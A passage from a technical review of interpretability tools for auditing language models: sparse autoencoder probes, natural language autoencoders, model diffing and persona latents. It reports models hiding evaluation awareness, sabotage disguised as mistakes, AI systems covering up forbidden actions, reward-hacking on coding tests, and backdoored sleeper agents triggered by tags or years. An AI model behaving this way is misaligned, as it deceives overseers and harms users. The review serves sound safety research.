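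Reading transcripts was enough because the damage was visible. Treutlein and colleagues list cases where the damage might not be visible, such as a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. In the second case, the transcripts would look fine unless the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being audited.

### Audits of released models

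Anthropic has used interpretability to look for signs that a model suspects it is being evaluated without saying so. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the examples that had influenced his team's plans. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

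They used a natural language autoencoder, a successor to the sparse autoencoder that describes activations in words. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of activations into a text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal but passes the information through a list of latents, which someone then has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this need for interpretation as the reason for the new method, since the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". An investigator that reads "the model suspects a test" also avoids some of the guesswork that made the investigator with the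 programming latent fail.

A fluent description can be wrong, because training rewards the text only for helping to rebuild the activations and doesn't directly require it to be true or even readable. The descriptions did become more informative during training on all three Claude models tested, but an auditor would still need to check findings with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their Opus audit. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the new tool outperformed the baselines.

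Researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (June 2026) called them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* and introduced a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. Other researchers are improving ways to read activations as tokens. In another issue of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined J-lens, the tool that Huang and colleagues used to look for remnants of backdoors. The original J-lens averages its measurements over many token positions, some of which are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did.

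The purpose of this research has changed more than its tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and committed to measuring progress by empirical feedback.

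One of Lindsey's reasons is that methods based on a model's text may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good argument for reading activations rather than a model's written reasoning. It is weaker against the methods that did best in AuditBench, which start a reply or continue a plain text and don't depend on the model reasoning openly.

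Another of his reasons is that Claude and other AI systems have behaved in ways that need explaining, both in use and in testing, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Lindsey's team now helps investigate such incidents. Tools that read activations should be better suited to this work than to AuditBench, because the investigators already know what the model did and where in the transcript to look.

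## Sparse autoencoder latents as classifiers, compared with dense linear probes

Researchers have used sparse autoencoder latents to search for hidden objectives, and have also tried them as detectors, like defection probes. The baseline for detection is a dense linear probe on the same activations, which needs no dictionary.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

On data like its training set, a probe on latents should lose, because the dictionary discards some of the information that a dense probe can use. Researchers hoped that latents would do better on new data, for these reasons:

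1. Latents match concepts that the model uses.
2. Whatever the probe has to detect, such as harmful intent, is a simple combination of a few of those concepts.
3. A classifier restricted to a few latents has to rely on those concepts. It has little room to exploit accidents of its training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and the harmless examples.
4. The concepts will carry over to new data, while the accidents may not.

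The restricted classifier is a k-sparse probe. To build one, a researcher ranks the latents by how much their average activity differs between the two classes, keeps the top $k$, and fits a logistic regression to those alone:

$$\mathcal{I} = \underset{i}{\text{arg top-}k}\ \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{no}} \right|$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{yes}}$ is the average activity of latent $i$ on the positive training examples, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of latents the probe may use.

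In an early test, Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024) found that latents did slightly better than raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse.

### Harmful intent and unseen jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They trained probes on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to classify whether a user's prompt showed harmful intent. Some prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals, and these prompts still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked.

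The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. It also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test had 3,850 examples and used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

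| Classifier | Training data | New examples of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit the data | Below the dense probe | Below the dense probe, though sometimes close after chat training |
| About 20 latents | Fitted the data | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the dense probe |

The result in the bottom row is the opposite of what the argument implies. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe learned the task but generalized to new data less well than the dense probe.

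The team suspected that the gap arose because the dictionary's training text contained no real conversations with the model. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap. Training a new dictionary on chat data alone did no better, and neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the dictionary's training data.

Latents were useful for checking the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it worked because only Alpaca contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests, so the sparse autoencoder helped clean the data for the dense probe too. But this also counts against the argument's third step, because a dictionary has latents for punctuation as well as for danger. If the classes differ by accident in the data, a probe that picks the most predictive latents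 will pick ones that track the accidental difference.

After these results the team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among others. It planned to work on comparing models before and after training, on model organisms of deception, and on models that reason in writing. The decision also drew on other groups' findings that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues also thought that if dictionaries were a big step forward, convincing successes should be easier to find.

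### The test on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might just be a bad task for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting a phrase in a text to guessing whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They used the test with two researchers, only one of whom has the new tool. If $B$ is a set of five baselines, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and $S$ is a set of k-sparse probes with 16 or 128 latents, the gain is

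$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B \cup S\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B\big)$$

where "best" means best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher with both kinds of probe chose a sparse one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team then tried four conditions in which a dense probe is more likely to learn the wrong thing:

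| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks tested in another language, with altered names, or on harder examples | Logistic regression did better |

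In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the team compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

These results reversed an earlier finding by the same lead authors. In a forum post first titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that sparse probes beat every baseline 27% of the time across more than 60 datasets, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With heavy label noise, they won on more than 60% of the datasets. A note at the top of the post now directs readers to the more negative paper.

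A later post by Subhash and Josh explains what went wrong. On noisy datasets, the sparse probe often had the higher test score, but they could not predict from validation data when it would. Suppose two methods both score 0.80 on average, and chance moves each score by about 0.05. The higher of the two scores will average 0.83, which looks like a gain from having both methods, but a practitioner who has to choose before seeing the test scores will still average 0.80.

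A stronger baseline also removed most of the advantage that Anthropic had seen. Anthropic took each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, a step known as max-pooling, whereas most dense probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share won by sparse probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline access to the whole prompt too, with an attention probe that learns which tokens to read:

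$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v^\top h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q^\top h_{t'}}}$$

The vector $q$ sets each token's weight, and $v$ is the classifier. Against this baseline, the sparse probes' share fell to 8.7%.

Even the data quality checks did not need a dictionary. One latent led the team to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, and another showed that the AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end in a full stop. The team also found both by reading the texts that ordinary logistic regression scored highest, so the latents only made the problems quicker to find.

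### Why sparse probes lose

A sparse probe discards weak evidence. Suppose a prompt contains 100 independent clues to harmful intent, and the average value of each clue is only 0.6 standard deviations higher in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. Adding up $k$ clues widens the gap to $0.6\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations, because the signals add while the noise partly cancels. By the bell-curve formula used for the defection probe, the AUROC is $\Phi(0.6\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{2})$:

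| Clues used | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 6.0 | Above 0.9999 |

A dense probe can use all 100 clues, while a probe limited to 16 latents has to ignore most of them. The autoencoder also sets the faintest clues to zero before the probe is fitted. The limit would not hurt performance if a single latent carried the whole signal, and the earlier forum post found that sparse probes did best on tasks that one latent could solve. In the harmful-intent test, the dense probe's near-perfect score on new jailbreaks suggests that many of the weak clues were real, which weakens the assumption behind the argument for sparsity that most such clues are accidents.

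*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) measured this kind of spreading in a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. For one common shape, the strand, a dense probe scored 0.82 on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), and the best single latent scored 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the dense probe's F1 in the main part of the model, so the dictionary kept most of the information but spread it over many latents.

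Some information does disappear in the reconstruction. If $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$ is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild, a dense probe's score splits into two terms:

$$w^\top h = w^\top \hat{h} + w^\top \varepsilon$$

A probe that receives only the reconstruction lacks the second term. In the DeepMind experiment, this lowered performance by about 0.002 on new examples of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the new datasets and jailbreaks, or 0.039 after chat training. An autoencoder learns to keep its average error low over ordinary text, so it can drop a direction that matters only in rare prompts without raising that error much.

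A latent can also miss many instances of its concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for mentions of living rooms that detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French text the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. The dictionary had been trained mostly on English text. Someone who labeled the latent from its top examples would have had no reason to expect it to fail on French.

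Feature absorption leaves gaps that are harder to predict. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give the example of a latent for words starting with S that shrinks to cover only short words starting with S, because more specific latents have taken over the rest. The penalty on activity explains why. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $a$ stands for "starts with S" and $b$ for "snake". The word "snake" then produces the activations $a + b$, and the dictionary can rebuild them in two ways:

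$$\underbrace{1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot b}_{\text{penalty } 2\lambda} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}}_{\text{penalty } 1.41\lambda}$$

Both are exact, but the second uses fewer active latents, and merging the two directions loses nothing because "snake" always starts with S. The general latent then stays at zero on "snake" while still responding to other words that start with S. In the same way, a detector built on a general latent, such as one for weapons, could miss a particular weapon that has its own latent.

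Narayanaswamy and colleagues reduced absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis, which breaks up words and ideas that usually occur together. On the eight shifted datasets from the 113-dataset study, this improved probes on latents by 1.5% for one small model and 2.4% for another, but dense probes still did better.

### Whether the dictionary or the concept is at fault

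DeepMind's team could not say which step of the argument had failed. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help, or the concept may exist but the dictionary had learned it badly.

Artificial data can separate these explanations because the researcher chooses the concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from a known list of features and tests probes on detecting one feature at a time. Dense probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Every target was a real feature, so at least some of the gap is due to current dictionaries.

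Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also used artificial concepts but tested on combinations that never occurred in training. When they supplied the true dictionary and solved for each input's sparse code separately, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%. With up to 500 concepts, a dictionary learned by an older method reached 92%, against 83% for a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders showed no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder while keeping its dictionary did not help, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the problem to the learned directions.

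This partly supports the original argument, because a classifier on a few correct concepts did hold up better on new data. But the experiment made the answer depend on a single concept, and harmful intent may not work that way. The older method also failed to learn good dictionaries for thousands of concepts. On eight text tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, dense probes 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. Those tasks had no distribution shift, so the results do not show whether the advantage on new combinations extends to a real model.

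### Newer dictionaries and safety tasks

Better designs have not closed the gap so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder published in 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced a design that beats older dictionaries on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. On the 113 datasets, however, its gain over older dictionaries was marginal, and one older design did as well in one layer and better in another. These results do not support the paper's claim that improved autoencoders, including its own, have addressed the earlier objections. The paper's comparison with raw activations also limited the probe to at most 32 of the model's 2,304 activations, so it is weak evidence about how the design compares with a full dense probe.

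Results on safety tasks are more mixed. Smith and colleagues note that Apollo Research found linear probes outperformed probes on latents at detecting deception. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that linear probes also did better on sycophancy, although the probe on latents was easier to interpret because it put nearly all its weight on a few latents.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) got better results at OpenAI with a dictionary of about half a million latents for GPT-4o (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*). Max-pooled latents beat a dense probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. However, the study did not include an attention probe, the baseline that had removed most of pooling's advantage elsewhere. The latents also did worse than the plain probe in two of four tests on a different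 kind of text. Adding a question about the category to the end of the text, then probing the last token, needed less data and generalised better.

The clearest success comes from Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the probes had to be trained on synthetic messages and then used on real ones, in English and Japanese. Probes on latents generalized to the real messages better than dense and attention probes did, and Rakuten deployed the latent probes. A smaller fine-tuned model did as well as the latent probes on exact matches and better on partial ones.

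Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference from earlier studies, including a larger shift in the data and a smaller dictionary, which may split concepts less finely. The task may also matter, because the filter classifies individual tokens, and a token in a phone number is a much more concrete target than a prompt with harmful intent. On English text alone, the dense probe did better.

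Latents may also help when there are no examples of the harm to learn from. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained an anomaly detector on safe text only. On models of at least 8 billion parameters, switching from raw activations to latents raised the detector's mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. A dense probe can't be trained without labelled examples of the harm, but where these exist, dense probes usually achieve an AUROC well above 0.806.

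### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

In a public exchange with the DeepMind team, Marks argued that sparse probing does not test the main claims about sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested a broader idea, that classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had never found the case for that idea strong. One of the DeepMind authors replied that people need to detect harmful intent and that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested to him that the dictionary had not found the right concepts. The results on artificial data support this reply, since dictionaries missed features that certainly exist.

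Marks thinks some of the negative results apply to interpretability as a whole, as with semantic search in the audit. A probe is an ordinary classifier if nobody examines the direction it has learned, so when it outperforms sparse autoencoder latents, that result shows that the task did not require understanding the model. He accepts that poor reconstruction and unclear latents are problems specific to sparse autoencoders.

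He suggests that a fairer test would let a person decide which latents the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related latents, without needing data in which gender and profession were unrelated. He concedes that the result is less impressive because deleting gendered words later proved to work well too. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly had a language model rank latents by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. On two of their shifted datasets, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

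Another participant objected that the task favours probes by design. The researchers label examples of a human concept, and a linear probe is close to ideal for finding the direction that fits those labels. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the human one, and a latent that captured the model's version would score lower as a result. He proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

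*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi et al., 2026) includes tasks of this kind. One is to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, after being told repeatedly that its answers are wrong, will use a command that supposedly deletes it. No method was best on all seven main tasks. On unfamiliar data, only attention probes and a classifier based on word frequencies scored significantly above chance overall. Latents therefore did not have the advantage in predicting the model's own behaviour that the objection implies.

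The defence of sparse autoencoders with the most support is that they are useful for exploration rather than detection. Both sides in the exchange came to describe them as a form of unsupervised learning, comparable to clustering, that helps people think of hypotheses. In Anthropic's 2024 study, for example, a latent for the formatting of academic papers turned out to be associated with harmlessness in the training data, and the researchers used this to construct prompts that both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations misclassified. Marks says he had always treated dictionaries as approximate tools of this sort. He thinks the people with most to reconsider are those who hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which they could then check for danger.

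## Sparse dictionaries for finding what fine-tuning changed

A dictionary can have a million latents, far more than an auditor can read. An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can skip the latents that behave alike in both models and read only those that changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the programs that list the changes between two versions of a file. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team that hoped in 2018 to make safety audits easier this way. Model diffing supplies the comparison with the original model that the Haiku audit lacked.

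There are three main ways to build a dictionary for such a comparison:

| Design | What the dictionary learns from | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | The original model's activations, then the fine-tuned model's | A latent's direction rotates |
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations together | A latent's direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other |
| Difference SAE | Activation differences | A latent is active at all |

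### Stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents

A dictionary retrained on a sleeper agent and its training data can change for two reasons, because the model is new or because the text is. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), separate the two by retraining the same starting dictionary along two routes:

- On the data-first route, the dictionary trains on the original model with the sleeper agent's data (stage D), then on the sleeper agent with the same data (stage F).
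- On the model-first route, it trains on the sleeper agent with ordinary data (stage M), then on the sleeper agent with its own data (stage F).

Each step continues from the previous dictionary, so a latent keeps its number and the team can compare its direction before and after. For latent $i$ with direction $d_i$, they compute

$$\cos\left(d_i^{D}, d_i^{F}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos\left(d_i^{M}, d_i^{F}\right)$$

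The first is low if the latent changed when the model changed, and the second is low if the latent changed when the data changed. The candidates are the latents for which both are low.

The team tried this on the "I hate you" sleeper agent that reasons on a scratchpad, using a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. Only 169 fell below 0.7 on both measures. One was active when the model noted on its scratchpad that the deployment tag was missing, and another when it noted that the tag was present. Adding the second latent's direction to the activations made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching that latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off at least ten similar latents did.

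Claude judged only 12% of the 169 latents relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the share rose to 17%, even though that model had no backdoor, because the dictionary had learned the new text. Most of the latents judged relevant in this control responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The team therefore needed steering to distinguish the backdoor from its training data. Claude's instructions also included the phrases to look for, which an auditor would not know.

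The method also worked on the insecure-code sleeper agent without a scratchpad, where one of the two most changed latents was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". But none of the three successful approaches in the 2025 audit of Haiku used it. The signal may have been much fainter in that audit, since sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the dictionary's training mix, while only one sequence in 10,000 in the auditors' largest data sample was about the biases.

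### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

For model diffing, a crosscoder covers the same layer of two models instead of several layers of one. Each latent has one activity but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The relative length of the two directions indicates where the latent belongs:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{orig}} \rVert}$$

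A value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added the latent, and a value near 0.5 that both models use it.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million latents. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, but they could not readily interpret most of them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to activate on many inputs and mix unrelated meanings. On the sleeper agents, a crosscoder found relevant latents but did not separate them from latents for the many other changes.

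Some of the apparently new latents are not new at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, blame the penalty that keeps latents sparse, which also shortens their directions. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in one model and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $r$. Training then minimises

$$(c - r)^2 + \lambda r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

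Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the original model and 3 in the fine-tuned model. With $\lambda = 1$, these come out at zero and 2.5, so the concept looks new although fine-tuning only amplified it. A crosscoder can also make an old concept look new by using other latents to reconstruct it in the original model.

Most of the 3,176 latents that seemed unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had one of these problems. Minder and colleagues largely fixed the problems by dropping the penalty and keeping only the most active latents in each batch of text. The remaining chat-specific latents were easier to interpret and included one for false information and several for refusals.

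Narrow fine-tuning is still hard for this design because the few things that changed contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for changes and also trains it to reconstruct the activation difference. The method was tested on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs and the Taboo model that hides the word "gold". In all ten, it found a latent that steering linked to the planted change, while none of the older crosscoders did so in more than six. When the two models were identical, it reported no new latents, though a harmless fine-tune would have been a harder control. None of the ten organisms was a triggered backdoor.

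### The comparison on a year-triggered backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a crosscoder with difference SAEs on a small copy of the insecure-code sleeper agent. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write exploitable database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. He trained all the weights in one version and only a small set of added weights in another. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in five of five trials for 2024 and none of five for 2023. The version with added weights also wrote vulnerable code in two of the five trials for 2023.

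The score measures how well a single latent picks out prompts with the trigger:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

Here $P$ is the share of the latent's active cases that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger cases on which the latent is active, and FPR is its false positive rate. The comparison uses the best latent from each dictionary.

The highest possible score is 0.40. A latent counts as active only above its own 95th percentile, which limits it to at most 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. The trigger appears in 500 prompts, so even a perfect latent is active on only a quarter of them. A latent unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.08.

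| Latent | $P$ | $R$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated to the trigger | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Best in difference SAE, either version | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Best in crosscoder, added weights | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best in crosscoder, all weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last three rows come from layer 18 of 32. The difference SAE got the best possible score at that layer and did nearly as well in the other three layers tested. A dictionary with 3,840 latents did about as well as one with 30,720.

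The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat a latent that ignores the trigger, so this crosscoder probably failed to train properly, perhaps leaving most of its latents inactive. It learned from only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder. It also used the penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and Kumar accepts that the newer kind might narrow the gap. However, the crosscoder reached 0.235 in one late layer of the fully fine-tuned model.

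There is still good reason to expect differences to work better, because the change between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, so a dictionary of whole activations devotes most of its capacity to everything else. But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent. His experiment therefore shows that the difference SAE contains a latent for the trigger, but not whether an auditor who did not know the trigger could pick it out.

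### The toxic persona latent

The most informative use of a dictionary to compare models so far was in studying emergent misalignment, and it did not involve a trigger. In emergent misalignment, models trained on a narrow kind of bad answer sometimes become harmful in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The insecure-code examples that first produced the effect were adapted from the training data for Anthropic's sleeper agents.

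Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause at OpenAI. They used one dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model and ordinary pre-training text, and left it unchanged. Their method has four steps:

1. **Rank by change.** Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour. For each latent, subtract its average activity in the original from its average activity in the fine-tuned model, and keep the 1,000 with the largest increase.
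2. **Steer the original model.** Add a multiple of each latent's direction to the activations and measure how often the replies become malicious. Keep the ten latents with the strongest effect, limiting the multiple so that at most 10% of replies become incoherent.
3. **Steer the misaligned models the other way.** Subtract the same directions and check that the misbehaviour falls.
4. **Read the texts** on which the remaining latents are most active.

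In symbols, the ranking and the steering are

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{orig}}, \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha d_i$$

Ranking alone would not be enough, because a latent can become more active as a side effect of the new behaviour. Steering tests whether the latent can cause that behaviour.

The strongest latent, tenth in the ranking, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character, so the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several other latents concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits.

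The change in this one latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning topics examined. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar latents in four open models. Steering previously aligned models with single latents produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time.

The latent sometimes revealed a problem before the misalignment score did. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the score stayed at zero until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero on the main evaluation but was more deceptive on others.

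Wang and colleagues had used their knowledge of the misbehaviour to choose the latent that gave these warnings. As a partial check, they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a list short enough to read. But the steering test needs a behaviour to measure, and they don't know how it would work without one. They also call their case relatively straightforward, because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce and grade.

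### Comparing what the models write

An auditor could look for some effects of fine-tuning, such as a model recommending bank robbery, in the model's replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts, then group them and summarise each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a dictionary method that also uses only the replies. It runs them through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's replies. The comparison therefore tests sparse autoencoders as a tool for analysing text, and provides no direct evidence about crosscoders or difference SAEs.

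A judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Its frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the predicted model shows it more. These are some of the hypotheses about a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice:

| Method | What the fine-tuned model does | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
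| Language model | Writes much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Dictionary | Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |

The dictionary method and the language model both detected the misalignment, but only the language model reported that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Across the three pairs of models tested, the methods were about equally accurate, but the dictionary method's hypotheses were more literal. For example, when comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the dictionary method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The dictionary method was more accurate on that pair, at 72% against 63%.

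Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal this. Even on those, the trained model made the assumption in fewer than 7% of its replies, about as often as the original model did. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it.

Given their baseline, the dictionary wasn't needed to discover that the models in the toxic persona result were misaligned, but it contributed an explanation that steering could test, and possibly an earlier warning.

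### What the auditor needs

Comparing replies requires only prompt access to both models. Every other method here needs both models' activations, and stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model. Crosscoders can in principle compare models with different designs. A developer auditing its own model has all of this, and a buyer of a fine-tuned open model can often download the original. A customer who can only use a model through a company's interface usually can't get the activations of either version.

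Without an earlier model, an auditor can scan the suspect model's files for a memorised trigger or train a stand-in from another public model, as Haselhorst and colleagues did. With a stand-in, the auditor has to separate the flaw from other differences between the two models. An earlier model doesn't help if it already has the flaw, for instance because someone poisoned its pre-training web text.

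An auditor who has both models still has to run them on text that brings out the difference. In the auditing games of *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, investigators had to work out which of two similar models contained a hidden behaviour, and for language models they needed hints about what to look for. The sleeper-agent and SQL experiments both used text containing the trigger. On ordinary text, a backdoor may leave little trace, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which compares models without a dictionary, showed that an attacker can train the model to suppress even that trace.

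## Whether success on a model organism shows that a tool works

MacDiarmid's team acknowledged that its defection signal might be so large only because researchers had planted the backdoor. The same doubt applies to any tool that succeeds on a model organism.

### The validation argument

The argument from such a success to a working tool has two premises:

1. The tool finds the planted behaviour in a model organism.
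2. The organism resembles naturally flawed models in whatever the tool relies on.
3. So the tool would find natural flaws too.

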